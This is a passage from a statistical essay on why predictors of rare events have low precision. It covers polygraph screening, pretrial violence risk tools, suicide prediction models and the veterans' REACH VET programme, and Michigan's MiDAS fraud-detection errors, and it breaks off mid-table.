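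The Council thought even 0.90 was better than anyone should expect from screening. The 57 studies it found good enough to use all concerned specific incidents, typically mock crimes in a laboratory. Someone who took part in a mock theft knows what a question about it refers to. A screening question such as whether an employee has ever revealed classified information to an unauthorised person is much vaguer, and an honest employee may worry about the answer. Fear of being disbelieved can also produce the same bodily responses as lying. The Council cited evidence that truthful members of stigmatised groups may respond this way, which would make false alarms more common among them. Spies also have a strong incentive to learn how to beat the test.

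*The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (National Research Council, 2003) concluded that the polygraph could distinguish lies from truth in specific incidents "at rates well above chance, though well below perfection", but was not accurate enough for federal agencies to rely on in screening employees. Because spies are so rare among employees, agencies would either accuse too many loyal people or miss too many serious threats.

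Doctors who screen for rare diseases with an imperfect test can usually follow a positive result with a more accurate one. Suppose such a test existed for spies, with 80% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, and that its errors were unrelated to the polygraph's. It would flag about 6 spies and 16 loyal employees among the 1,606 people who failed the polygraph at the sensitive setting, a precision of 29%. The Council found that no such follow-up test existed. It advised that if agencies screened at all, a failed polygraph should only prompt a detailed investigation and never justify action against an employee by itself.

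### The case for keeping the polygraph

Supporters of polygraph screening disputed the evidence on accuracy. The American Polygraph Association cited 80 research projects since 1980 that it said showed accuracy between 80% and 98%. It conceded that most of the projects concerned specific events, but argued that screening relies on the same bodily measurements and so should not be much less accurate. The Central Intelligence Agency cited classified research of its own.

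Even if the polygraph matched the highest of these figures, catching 98% of the spies and clearing 98% of the loyal employees, it would flag about 200 loyal people among the Council's 10,000. Only 4.7% of the people it flagged would be spies.

The better argument for screening rests on deterrence and admissions rather than detection. People who expect a polygraph test may decide against leaking secrets or applying for a sensitive job, and people taking one may admit to things investigators would otherwise never have learned. A 1983 review by the congressional Office of Technology Assessment found that security officials at the National Security Agency were more interested in these admissions than in the test results. In 2000 a panel of experts convened by the House intelligence committee called the polygraph an essential part of counterintelligence, while accepting that its results were not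 definitive.

Admissions made during a polygraph test largely avoid the base-rate problem because investigators can check them, which they can't do with a suspicious chart alone. The test can also deter potential spies without being precise, as long as they fear it. Neither benefit requires a sensitive threshold, so an agency could in principle keep both while failing very few people.

The Council accepted that screening probably had some value for these purposes. It argued that this value comes from people's belief in the polygraph, which is separate from the test's accuracy, and that the same belief creates risks. Officials who trust the test may relax other precautions, such as periodic reinvestigations. Agencies may lose skilled people who come under suspicion because of false alarms, or who fear that they will. The Council added that a programme that fails only a few employees may deter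 violations and elicit admissions, but will catch only a small proportion of the serious violators who do not confess.

Nobody had good evidence on how much screening deters. The Council based its judgement on field reports and indirect evidence, so it remained unknown whether deterrence was large enough to outweigh these drawbacks.

### What the Department of Energy did

In April 2003, the department first responded by proposing to keep its screening programme. Spencer Abraham, the energy secretary, argued that this was compatible with the Council's findings because the department used the polygraph only alongside other information and only to trigger further investigation. Senator Jeff Bingaman warned that relying on such an inaccurate technique could create a false sense of confidence, and Senator Pete Domenici asked the department to reconsider.

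By September the deputy secretary, Kyle McSlarrow, was recommending that the number of employees subject to polygraph screening be cut from potentially more than 20,000 to about 4,500. He also wanted random tests, citing the Council's view that these probably deter more than tests on a predictable schedule. The final rule, issued in 2006, required a specific cause for polygraph screening. The department expected to test between 2,000 and 2,500 people in 2006–2007, and its guidelines prohibited denying anyone access to information or programmes solely because of a polygraph result.

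"Specific cause" covered employees about whom a counterintelligence evaluation had raised concerns and people involved in a particular incident, but also people whom another agency required to take the test and people picked at random. The base rate is higher only among those tested on real grounds for suspicion. If 1 in 20 of them were a real threat, about 21% of those who failed at the Council's sensitive setting would be real threats, instead of 0.5%. Random tests have the same low precision as before, so the case for them rests on deterrence.

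The Council's argument had less influence elsewhere in the government. The Congressional Research Service, citing press reports, noted that in 2008 the Pentagon increased its counterintelligence screening and planned to issue hand-held lie detectors to troops in Afghanistan. Stephen Fienberg, the statistician who led the Council's study, said that sending untested devices into the field made a mockery of the Council's recommendations.

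### The likelihood ratio

The number by which an alarm multiplies the odds of an event is called the likelihood ratio. It equals recall divided by the false-positive rate:

odds after an alarm = odds before × likelihood ratio

The odds after an alarm are precision / (1 − precision), and the odds before it are base rate / (1 − base rate). Solving for the likelihood ratio gives the value that a chosen precision requires:

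required likelihood ratio = [precision / (1 − precision)] × [(1 − base rate) / base rate]

For a precision of 50% the first bracket is 1, so the required likelihood ratio is 0.97 / 0.03, or about 32, at a 3% base rate and 99 at a 1% base rate. Meehl and Rosen's condition is the same inequality with the reciprocal taken of both sides. A test is more accurate than always predicting "no" when its likelihood ratio exceeds the odds against the event.

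The formula puts systems from different fields on one scale:

| Predictor | Base rate | Likelihood ratio | Needed for 50% precision | Actual precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finley's tornado forecasts | 1.8% | 21 | 54 | 28% |
| Meehl's psychosis sign | 10% | 5.7 | 9 | 39% |
| Polygraph, sensitive setting | 0.1% | 5 | 999 | 0.5% |
| Polygraph, strict setting | 0.1% | 51 | 999 | 4.9% |

Finley's alarms had a likelihood ratio almost four times that of Meehl's sign, yet they were right less often because tornadoes were rarer than psychosis. The two polygraph rows show that a test's likelihood ratio depends on the threshold used. The stricter threshold raised the ratio tenfold but missed six more spies.

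### Predicting violence before trial

American courts use risk-assessment tools for more than a million defendants a year, and a "high risk" label can influence whether a judge jails someone before trial. In *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, Pollanen (2026) applied the formula to their use in predicting whether a defendant will be arrested for a violent felony if released. In most places this happens to 2% to 5% of defendants, usually over 6 to 24 months. Pollanen estimated from published validation studies that current tools have likelihood ratios of about 2 to 6 at the thresholds courts use.

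| Base rate | Needed for 25% precision | Needed for 50% precision | Needed for 75% precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.0 | 9.0 | 27 |
| 5% | 6.3 | 19 | 57 |
| 3% | 10.8 | 32.3 | 97 |
| 2% | 16.3 | 49 | 147 |

At a 3% base rate, likelihood ratios of 2 to 6 correspond to a precision between 6% and 16%. Choosing a more common outcome can hide this low precision. For COMPAS, a widely used commercial tool, Pollanen estimated a likelihood ratio of 4.3 in data from Broward County, Florida, where the base rate was 17.3%. At that base rate, about 47% of its alarms are correct, but with the same likelihood ratio and a 3% base rate, only about 12% would be correct. Precision is also much higher for arrests of any kind, which follow 20% to 30% of releases. At a 25% base rate, a likelihood ratio of 3 is enough for half the alarms to be correct.

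People often try to fix a disappointing model by recalibrating its scores. Pollanen proves that this cannot raise the likelihood ratio if it keeps defendants in the same order, because the same people remain above any corresponding threshold. Better precision would require more informative data or a stricter threshold, and a stricter threshold would miss more of the people who go on to commit violence.

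Heavy policing can make the limit worse. Many tools add up items such as past arrests and pending charges, and people in heavily policed areas collect more of these even if they never commit a violent offence. Pollanen models two groups that are equally likely to offend, but the non-offenders in one group have more of these items on record.

Suppose a tool screens a lightly policed group and a heavily policed group for five markers, and labels anyone with at least four of them high risk. Each marker appears in 70% of future offenders in both groups, but in 20% of non-offenders in the lightly policed group and 30% in the heavily policed one. If the markers are independent and 3% of each group will offend, the tool's precision, the share of people labeled high risk who go on to offend, is 71% in the lightly policed group and 35% in the heavily policed one. Real markers overlap heavily, so real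 tools have much lower precision in both groups.

Pollanen uses the model to show the direction of the effect, not its size in any real court. The model assumes that future offenders in both groups have the same number of markers. If heavy policing also adds markers to future offenders' records, the tool flags more of them and the gap narrows.

The 50% benchmark is also open to dispute. Pollanen borrows it from the civil standard of proof, "more likely than not", but only as an analogy, since American law has not settled how probable a future crime must be to justify detention. A judge who thought violence much worse than needless detention could accept a lower precision. At 12% precision, if everyone with the label were detained, about seven of every eight people jailed would not otherwise have been arrested for violence. Releasing them with closer supervision would be easier to defend,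 because each false alarm would do less harm.

Judges may already discount these labels. Pollanen cites research by Stevenson in which the Public Safety Assessment, another common tool, had little effect on detention rates. Pollanen suggests that judges may sense how little information a high-risk label provides, but they could also have ignored the tool for unrelated reasons.

Pollanen recommends that risk reports state the uncertainty in plain language and give the number of people a court would have to detain to prevent one violent offence, which is 1 divided by the precision. For COMPAS at a 3% base rate, that number would be between eight and nine. This figure is reliable only if arrests are a fair measure of violence. The true number is lower if many violent offences never lead to an arrest, and higher if some arrests are mistaken.

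## Suicide prediction and the measures proposed in place of accuracy, 2006–2026

Meehl doubted in 1956 that psychologists should spend their time looking for signs of suicide in test results. By the 2010s, researchers had built statistical models that calculate a risk score from the diagnoses, prescriptions, hospital stays and past suicide attempts in a patient's records, and a health service could update the scores of millions of patients every month.

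Belsher, Smolenski and colleagues (2019), in *Prediction Models for Suicide Attempts and Deaths*, reviewed 64 such models from 17 studies covering more than 14 million people in five countries. Most models scored 0.80 or higher on what the review called global classification accuracy, but in most of them, no more than 1% of the people flagged as likely to die by suicide did so. The researchers concluded that the models classified people accurately overall but that "their accuracy of predicting a future event is near 0", and that the models were not ready for clinical use.

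The word "accuracy" in that quotation means precision. Neither figure shows whether the models are useful. If 0.80 is the share of correct predictions, always predicting "no" would score higher, at over 99%. A precision of 1% can also be very informative. About 15 in 100,000 Americans die by suicide each year, so a group in which 1% die by suicide within a year has more than 60 times the usual risk.

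### The case against prediction

In its 2022 guideline on self-harm, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which issues clinical guidance for England, told staff not to use risk tools or scales to predict suicide or further self-harm, or to decide who should get treatment and who should go home. Instead, it told them to assess what each person needs and how to keep that person safe.

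One reason for such a rule is that most alarms are false. Another is that most people who die by suicide were never in the high-risk group, so a clinic that gives less care to "low-risk" patients reduces care for most of those who will die. This danger is greatest when clinics use a tool to ration care, and much smaller when they use it only to add help for the people it flags, without reducing anyone else's care.

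Some critics had set standards that a tool could meet and still have very low precision. *The 'double whammy' of low prevalence in clinical risk prediction* (Fanshawe and Fazel, 2021) describes a review that rejected all 35 suicide prediction studies it assessed, for a high risk of bias or for falling short of 80% recall and 50% specificity. At a 1% base rate, a tool that just met both targets would flag about half of all patients, with a precision of 1.6%.

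Fanshawe and Fazel also calculated that for half of a predictor's alarms to be correct at a 1% base rate, the people it flags must have at least 50 times the risk of everyone else. They cite an estimate that the best machine-learning models for suicide achieve an odds ratio of about 12, which would limit precision to about 11% at that base rate.

Larger datasets and more complex models have not removed this limit. A common rule of thumb is to have at least ten events for every risk factor a model considers, but one machine-learning study examined 2,978 risk factors in data with 222 suicide events. *Complex modeling with detailed temporal predictors does not improve health records-based suicide risk prediction* (2023) compared a simple model with a combination of several complex ones for predicting suicide attempts within 90 days of a mental health visit. Among the 1% of visits with the highest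 scores, precision was 10.4% for the simple model and 11.1% for the combination.

### AUROC against the precision–recall curve

If accuracy is uninformative and precision is always low, researchers need another way to tell good models from bad ones, and many use AUROC. *Predicting Suicide Attempts and Suicide Deaths Following Outpatient Visits* (Simon, Johnson and colleagues, 2018) reported it for two outcomes within 90 days of a mental health visit. The last column below is calculated from the paper's other figures.

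| Outcome | AUROC | Recall in the top 5% of scores | Precision in the top 5% | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide attempt | 0.851 | 43% | 5.4% | 0.63% |
| Suicide death | 0.861 | 48% | 0.26% | 0.027% |

The models ranked patients about equally well for both outcomes. For each, the 5% of patients ranked highest had roughly nine times the average risk. Precision was about 20 times higher for attempts only because attempts were much more common.

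AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots recall against the false-positive rate at every alarm threshold. AUPRC is the area under the precision–recall curve, which plots precision against recall. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5 at any base rate, but an AUPRC about equal to the base rate. An AUPRC of 0.05 is therefore no better than chance if 5% of people have the event, but impressive if only 0.05% do.

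Proponents of precision–recall curves argue that ROC curves make false alarms hard to see when the event is rare. Suppose 50 people in a population of 100,000 will die by suicide. A system that catches all 50 and raises 1,000 false alarms has a false-positive rate of about 1%, so it looks almost perfect on an ROC curve. A precision–recall curve would show its low precision, since less than 5% of the people it flags will die by suicide.

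Many researchers have gone on to claim that AUPRC is the better summary whenever events are rare. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues dispute this in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*. They prove that the two areas can be written in nearly the same form:

AUROC = 1 − average of (false-positive rate)

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − base rate) × average of (false-positive rate / share of people flagged)

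AUROC and AUPRC both average over the people who have the event, with the alarm threshold set at each person's score in turn. AUROC counts every mistake equally, but AUPRC gives much more weight to mistakes among the highest scores because it divides by the share of people flagged, which is tiny there.

A ranked list of ten people, two of whom have the event, shows the difference. Each of the last two rows corrects one mistake in the first row by swapping a person who has the event with the person ranked just above them.

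| Ranks of the two people with the event | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| 2nd and 6th | 0.69 | 0.42 |
| 1st and 6th | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| 2nd and 5th | 0.75 | 0.45 |

AUROC rises by the same amount either way, while AUPRC rises almost eight times as much for the correction at the top. The better measure depends on how people will use the list, not on how rare the event is. McDermott and colleagues recommend AUPRC when, for example, a laboratory can afford to test only a few candidate drug molecules, because the top of the list matters most. They recommend AUROC for early cancer screening, where the aim is to miss as few cases as possible, because the mistakes that matter are the cases with low scores. They also prefer AUROC for comparing models before anyone knows how the models will be used.

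Their other objection is that choosing models by AUPRC can be unfair, because high scores come mostly from groups in which the event is common, and so improvements in those groups tend to be rewarded. In a simulation with two groups whose base rates were 5% and 1%, repeatedly choosing the changes that most improved AUPRC favoured the 5% group, and in one version the ranking within the 1% group got worse. Choosing by AUROC improved both groups together. Real datasets gave weaker support, with mixed results where the groups had similar base rates and the expected bias appearing mainly where the rates differed more.

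McDermott and colleagues searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that called AUPRC better for rare events. Of these, 167 cited nothing in support and another 135 cited only papers that did not make the claim. The source these papers cited most often had argued that the precision–recall curve can be more informative, not the area under it. McDermott and colleagues do not object to publishing the curve, which lets a hospital read off the precision at the recall it wants. The area alone does not provide that information.

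Their advice does not fully suit every suicide prevention programme. A service that can telephone only one patient in a thousand gains nothing from a better ranking of the other 999, but that improvement counts fully towards AUROC. AUPRC better reflects what such a service needs, though using it may disadvantage groups with lower suicide rates. Precision and recall at the threshold the service will use are more relevant than the area under any curve.

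When the base rate changes, the ranking of systems by precision is more stable than precision itself. Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *HALLMARK*, tested tools that look for invented references in scientific papers. They put the share of invented references in realistic use at about 2%. When they varied the base rate from 1% to 5%, the tools' ranking by precision hardly changed. At any given base rate, the ranking depends only on each tool's likelihood ratio. The precision figures below are calculated from the recall and false-positive rates of three of the AI models they tested.

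| Model | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision at 1% | Precision at 2% | Precision at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.6% | 5.0% | 8.8% | 16.3% | 33.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.6% | 15.4% | 5.6% | 10.7% | 23.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91.1% | 70.2% | 1.3% | 2.6% | 6.4% |

A buyer can therefore use a test with an unrealistic base rate to rank detectors by precision, provided their recall and false-positive rates hold outside the test. But the most precise detector may not be the best. Gemini missed more than half of the invented references. At a 2% base rate, switching to Claude would catch 86 more in every 10,000 references but would also raise about 1,020 more false alarms. The switch is an improvement only if catching one invented reference justifies about 12 needless checks.

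### Calibration

Someone deciding whether to act on a risk score needs to know how large the risk is. Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2024), in *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models*, argue that critics of suicide prediction have focused on labels such as "high risk" when they should ask for probabilities. A label treats everyone in the group alike, and it separates two people with nearly the same risk if they fall on opposite sides of the cut-off. With probabilities, a clinician can set a different cut-off for a patient with a supportive family than for one who lives alone.

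Seyedsalehi and Fazel's example is OxSATS, a calculator that Fazel helped to develop. It uses 11 facts about a person who has come to hospital after self-harm to estimate the chance of suicide within 12 months. The developers built it with Swedish records of more than 37,000 people. In external validation it had a c-index, the equivalent of AUROC for outcomes followed over time, of 0.77, and its probabilities agreed reasonably well with how often suicide occurred. Seyedsalehi and Fazel say that research on suicide prediction has almost entirely overlooked this agreement, and that some older scales cannot be checked for it because they do not give probabilities.

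Researchers usually check predicted risks with a calibration plot. They group people by predicted risk and plot the share of each group who had the event against the group's average prediction. The points lie on the diagonal if the predictions are right, below it if the model overestimates risk, and above it if the model underestimates risk.

Two numbers summarise the plot. To find them, researchers fit a line on the scale of log-odds, which is the logarithm of the odds of an event:

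log-odds of the event = intercept + slope × predicted log-odds

Researchers usually estimate the calibration intercept with the calibration slope held at 1, so that it shows whether predictions are too high or too low overall. The ideal is 0. An intercept of −0.69 means that the true odds are half the predicted odds, so people with a predicted risk of 1% have a true risk of about 0.5%.

The calibration slope measures whether predicted risks are spread out by the right amount, with 1 as the ideal. A slope below 1 means that high predictions are too high and low predictions too low, which often happens when a model has fitted chance patterns in the data used to build it. If a model with a slope of 0.5 is accurate for people it puts at 1% risk, then people it puts at 10% have an actual risk of about 3.2%, and people it puts at 0.1% have an actual risk of about 0.3%.

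Both numbers require a lot of data when the event is rare. If 1,000 people each have a 1% risk, about 10 will have the event on average, but chance could easily produce anything from 4 to 17. A calibration plot can therefore make a sound model look poor or a bad one look acceptable. The uncertainty is greatest for the few people with high scores, who are also the people a programme is most likely to contact.

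In a 2019 paper, Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues gave an example of the harm miscalibration can do. Two British calculators for the risk of heart disease, QRISK2 and a version of the Framingham score, had almost the same AUROC (0.771 and 0.776). At the 20% risk threshold then used for treatment, QRISK2 would have selected 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, while the Framingham version would have selected 206 because it overestimated risk. A buyer who compared only the AUROCs would have chosen the Framingham version, which would have selected nearly twice as many men for treatment.

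Methods for handling rare events can also distort predicted probabilities. *Using Administrative Data to Predict Suicide After Psychiatric Hospitalization* (Kessler et al., 2020) used data with about three suicides for every 1,000 hospital stays. Algorithms that aim for overall accuracy tend to neglect such rare cases, so the researchers trained theirs on equal numbers of suicides and other cases. Without correction, a model trained this way would put a typical patient's risk at about 50% instead of 0.3%. The researchers then reweighted the records to recover realistic probabilities. If a developer leaves out that step, the AUROC will not reveal the error.

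### Net benefit

In *Decision Curve Analysis*, Vickers and Elkin (2006) proposed a measure of whether using a model does more good than harm, which good calibration alone does not show. The measure requires the user to specify how high a risk must be before acting is worthwhile.

Call that risk *t*. Let *B* be the benefit of acting on a person who would have the event, and *H* the harm of acting on a person who would not. At a risk of exactly *t*, the expected benefit and harm are equal:

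*t* × *B* = (1 − *t*) × *H*

Therefore, *H* / *B* = *t* / (1 − *t*). A person who would act at a 1% risk accepts up to 99 false alarms for each true one. If they would act only at a 10% risk, the limit is nine.

If a system raises TP true alarms and FP false ones among *n* people, the total good it does is TP × *B* − FP × *H*. Dividing by *n* and by *B*, and replacing *H* / *B*, gives:

net benefit = TP/*n* − (FP/*n*) × *t* / (1 − *t*)

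This is Peirce's profit formula of 1884 in different units, with *t* fixing the ratio of loss to profit.

In an invented population of 100,000 people, 50 will die by suicide within a year. A model flags 1,000 people, including 15 of the 50. Its recall is 30%, its precision is 1.5%, and its accuracy is just under 99%, lower than the 99.95% for flagging nobody. The table gives the net benefit per 100,000 people of following the model and of acting on everyone. Acting on nobody always has a net benefit of zero.

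| Risk at which acting is worthwhile (*t*) | False alarms accepted per true one | Follow the model | Act on everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 4,999 | +14.8 | +30.0 |
| 0.1% | 999 | +14.0 | −50 |
| 1% | 99 | +5.1 | −960 |
| 10% | 9 | −94 | −11,056 |

At *t* = 1%, the calculation is 15 − 985/99, or about +5, so the model is as valuable as one that found five of the people who would die and raised no false alarms. Those five people would not necessarily survive, since the help they get may not work. At *t* = 10%, the calculation is 15 − 985/9, or about −94, so the model does more harm than good.

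The model breaks even when *t* equals its precision, 1.5%. An intervention that is worthwhile only at higher risks, such as admitting someone to hospital against their will, would need a more precise model. If *t* is below about 0.035%, it is better to help everyone. For example, a poster with a crisis line's number costs so little per person that there is no point in predicting who needs it. Between these two values, the model is the best of the three options. Interventions in this range might include a telephone call or a conversation about how to stay safe.

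The −94 also shows why miscalibration matters. If the model had given these 1,000 people correct risks, averaging 1.5%, a doctor who acted only on risks above 10% would have acted on few or none of them. The loss arises if the model wrongly puts their risks above 10% and the doctor relies on those estimates. On average, a well-calibrated model should do no worse than acting on nobody, provided its users act only on risks above their own *t*.

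Someone still has to choose *t*, and patients, clinicians and payers may disagree about it. Vickers and Elkin proposed plotting net benefit over a range of reasonable values, in what they called a decision curve, so that readers can look up the result for the value they prefer. Net benefit is also calculated as if people without an alarm get the same care as before. If a clinic discharges them because the model classified them as low-risk, the formula leaves out the harm to the 35 people the model missed.

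### The precision at which help pays for itself

Ronald Kessler of Harvard Medical School, who had helped build a suicide model for US veterans, argued in a 2019 reply to Belsher and colleagues that the value of a prediction depends on how often it is right, how serious the event is and how well the available help works. Ross, Zuromski, Kessler and colleagues quantified this argument in *Accuracy Requirements for Cost-effective Suicide Risk Prediction Among Primary Care Patients* (2021).

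Ross and colleagues simulated American adults with a family doctor, among whom 15 in 100,000 die by suicide each year and 175 in 100,000 make an attempt. Everyone flagged by a hypothetical model had a short extra appointment and an offer of help. One kind of help was a safety plan and a few follow-up telephone calls, which cost $96 and reduced attempts by 17%. The other was a course of cognitive behavioural therapy, which cost $1,088 and reduced attempts by 53%. They took these effects from pooled trials and counted a programme as cost-effective if it gained a year of healthy life for $150,000 or less.

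| | Follow-up calls | Therapy |
|---|---|---|
| Precision needed for attempts within a year | 0.8% | 1.7% |
| Precision needed for deaths within a year | 0.07% | 0.15% |
| Recall needed at a 5% false-positive rate | 17% | 36% |

A programme that included calls could be worth paying for even if more than 99.9% of the people it flagged would not have died by suicide within the year. Appointments and calls for 100,000 people flagged at the break-even precision would cost about $17 million. About 790 of those people would otherwise attempt suicide, and the calls would prevent roughly 130 attempts and 12 deaths.

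Other branches of medicine accept similar odds. Ross and colleagues point out that American guidelines recommend offering stroke-prevention drugs to some patients with an annual risk of 0.6% to 2%, and drugs to prevent breast cancer to women with an annual risk above 0.3%. Most of those patients would have stayed well without treatment, but their prescriptions are not usually called false alarms.

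Three published suicide prediction models had a precision of 0.1% to 0.3% for deaths, or 2% to 6% for attempts, at a 5% false-positive rate. All three met the threshold for calls, and some also met the threshold for therapy.

These thresholds depend heavily on how well the interventions work. If calls were half as effective as assumed, the precision needed when predicting attempts would double to 1.6%. The trials mostly enrolled people who went to an emergency department, often after an attempt, and people who get an unexpected call because of a computer's score may respond differently. For that reason, Ross and colleagues recommended pilot programmes and considered a large-scale rollout premature. The gains would also be modest. With 25% recall and a 5% false-positive rate, calls would reduce the suicide rate by about 3%, and therapy would reduce it by about 10%.

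Fanshawe and Fazel reach a similar position from a clinical perspective. They think knowing that a patient's risk is 5% or 10% instead of 1% can be useful, because it may prompt a safety plan or draw attention to something treatable. But they would not use a tool alone to decide who gets help, and they note that some effective ways of preventing suicide don't require individual prediction.

### The veterans' programme

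The US Veterans Health Administration had started using such a model nationally in 2017. Its programme, REACH VET, scores about six million patients every month and flags the 0.1% with the highest risk at each facility. A coordinator notifies each flagged patient's clinician, who reviews the treatment, contacts the patient and may offer a safety plan or closer support.

The model's developers had judged it mainly by how far it concentrated risk. Patients in the top 0.1% of predicted risk died by suicide at 30 times the overall rate. That figure gives neither precision nor recall. *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration's REACH VET suicide prediction model* (Harris, Finlay and Meerwijk, 2025) calculated both by applying the model to records from five months of 2018 and following patients for 30 days.

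| Monthly average | Suicide deaths | Suicide attempts or deaths |
|---|---|---|
| All 6,277,109 patients | 179 | 2,236 |
| The 6,276 flagged patients | 3.4 | 325 |
| Precision | 0.054% | 5.2% |
| Recall | 1.9% | 14.5% |

The model's accuracy for deaths works out at 99.9%. Even a perfect model would have had a precision of only about 2.8%, because the list contains far more patients than died. Low recall is the more serious weakness, since the list had room for all 179 patients who died but included only three or four. The model did much better on attempts, although its developers had not trained it to predict them.

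The 30-day period makes the precision look worse than it would over a year. Kessler and colleagues reported that among veterans leaving psychiatric hospitals, the suicide rate was highest in the first week, at more than 1,100 per 100,000 person-years, and fell to less than a quarter of that in the second half of the year. Yet only about 0.02% of patients died by suicide in the first week, compared with about 0.3% over the whole year. Precision therefore tends to rise with longer follow-up even as the daily risk falls. To compare periods fairly, the researchers also expressed precision as suicides per 100 patient-years.

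*Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment* (McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues, 2021) reports a longer follow-up of REACH VET. Of 30,288 flagged patients, 84 (0.28%) died by suicide within six months. The model was therefore precise enough by Ross and colleagues' standard, since 0.28% is already four times the annual precision they required for follow-up calls and nearly twice what they required for therapy.

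To test whether the outreach saved lives, McCarthy and colleagues compared flagged patients with those in the next 0.2% of scores, just below the cut-off. They made the same comparison for patients whom the model would have flagged in 2014 and 2015, before the programme existed. The table gives the share who died by suicide within six months.

| | Top 0.1% | Next 0.2% | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
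| Before the programme | 0.25% | 0.18% | 0.07 points |
| During the programme | 0.28% | 0.16% | 0.12 points |

If the programme had prevented deaths, the difference should have shrunk. It grew by 0.05 percentage points, but with so few deaths the true change could have been anything from a fall of 0.04 points to a rise of 0.15.

Flagged patients had fewer psychiatric admissions, more new safety plans and fewer recorded suicide attempts. The share with a recorded attempt fell by an estimated 5 percentage points after adjustment for age and sex, and by 2 points without adjustment. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because the groups' trends already differed slightly before the model flagged anyone. The programme also started slowly. Staff reached about a third of the patients flagged in March 2017, and about 61% by December 2018.

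Dent, Cooper and McCarthy (2025), in *The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans at High Risk of Suicide*, repeated the analysis of deaths with more patients and up to two years of follow-up, and again found no association between the programme and suicide. They estimated the ratio of the suicide rate during the programme to the rate expected without it. A ratio of 0.83 would match the 17% reduction Ross and colleagues had assumed for calls. At 12 months the ratio was 1.25 (95% confidence interval 0.94 to 1.67), and the interval excludes a reduction of that size. At 24 months the ratio was 0.92 (0.68 to 1.24), and the interval includes it. Dent and colleagues calculated that they would have needed about 1.4 million patients, more than five times as many as they had, to detect a 10% difference over a year.

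REACH VET therefore supports only part of the case for low-precision predictors. A model can be wrong about death in nearly all its alarms and still identify a group in which one in 20 patients will attempt suicide or die within a month. Outreach to these patients may reduce attempts, but nobody has shown that it reduces deaths. A randomised trial would give a clearer answer than comparisons between periods, but in 2024 Seyedsalehi and Fazel knew of no such trial for any suicide prediction model.

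### Which measures to report

Van Calster, Collins and colleagues gave general guidance on these choices in a 2024 paper on medical AI. They assessed 32 measures against two criteria. The first was that a model's expected score should be best when it gives the correct probabilities, as with Brier's score. The second was that a measure should either cover only statistical performance or, if it is meant to reflect the value of decisions, weigh the two kinds of error properly. F1, an average of precision and recall that is popular in machine learning, was the only measure to fail both.

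They recommended that every study of a model report four things:

- the AUROC
- a calibration plot
- net benefit, with a decision curve over a reasonable range of thresholds
- a plot of the predicted risks, drawn separately for people who had the event and people who did not

The list omits accuracy, AUPRC and precision. Van Calster and colleagues consider precision and recall useful for describing performance at one threshold, but poor grounds for choosing between models, because either can be improved at the other's expense.

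The list suits researchers and hospital statisticians better than ministers. Three of its four items are graphs, and none shows how many people a programme will contact or how many of them would have come to harm. Those counts are easy to give for a programme already in use, such as REACH VET. In a typical month it flags about 6,300 patients. Three or four of them die by suicide within 30 days, as do about 175 patients it did not flag.

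Studies of suicide prediction have seldom reported calibration, even though TRIPOD, the main reporting guideline for prediction models, has recommended it since 2015. Seyedsalehi and Fazel also want more external validation in large samples and more research on whether promising models help patients. But they reject blanket calls to abandon suicide prediction, and consider such calls out of line with the rest of medicine.

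## Welfare fraud detection, 2013–2026

Calling patients flagged as at risk of suicide can be worthwhile even when nearly all the flags are wrong, partly because an unneeded call does little harm. Welfare agencies use similar predictors to decide whose claims to check for fraud, and their false alarms can do much more harm. Some people lose an hour finding documents, while others have a payment suspended or are told they owe thousands of dollars. In Michigan and the UK, official figures later showed how many of the alarms had been right.

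### Michigan's automated fraud findings

In 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced MiDAS, a $47 million computer system, to detect fraudulent claims for unemployment benefits. According to Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, MiDAS ran for almost two years without active human oversight. In most cases the computer alone determined that a claimant had committed fraud, and the agency imposed a penalty. One woman, whom the state later cleared, told Northern Express that she had received a bill for almost $9,000.

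These alarms could automatically become findings of fraud, so officials did not need a published hit rate to act on them. The first figures on how often the findings were right came from appeals. In February 2016 the state auditor reported that the fraud finding was upheld in only 8% of appeals, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). People who appeal probably have better cases than those who don't, so this figure could not be applied to everyone accused. But people who did not appeal had not necessarily accepted the findings. The auditor also found that in 2014 the agency had failed to notify accused people properly, which kept them from appealing in time.

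Late in 2016 the agency reviewed some of the cases itself. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that the system had flagged 53,633 cases and that 93% of the findings reviewed were wrong. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017) gave the counts behind this percentage, with no fraud found in 20,965 of the 22,427 cases reviewed.

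The 93% became the best-known figure about MiDAS, often as the error rate of the whole system. It was too high for that. In Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), an update on a further batch of about 28,000 cases, the agency had so far reversed 47.5% of the findings and confirmed the rest. The final results came that August, in Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017):

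| Who decided the case | Findings reviewed | Reversed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% | 15% |
| Investigator, after a computer alarm | 22,589 | 44% | 56% |
| All | 62,784 | 70% | 30% |

The review left out 4,955 findings that people had already appealed. Whatever happened in those cases, overall precision would be between 28% and 35%. The agency refunded more than $20.8 million.

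Rarity was only one reason for the low precision. Records obtained by the Detroit Free Press pointed to a fault in importing data that often left the system without information it needed. The reviews covered only people whom the agency had already accused, so they did not measure how common fraud was or how much of it MiDAS missed.

### Counting fraud and error together

In most of the cases it reversed, the Michigan agency concluded that people had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. The same review therefore supports two very different figures for precision:

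| What counts as a correct alarm | Correct alarms out of 62,784 | Precision |
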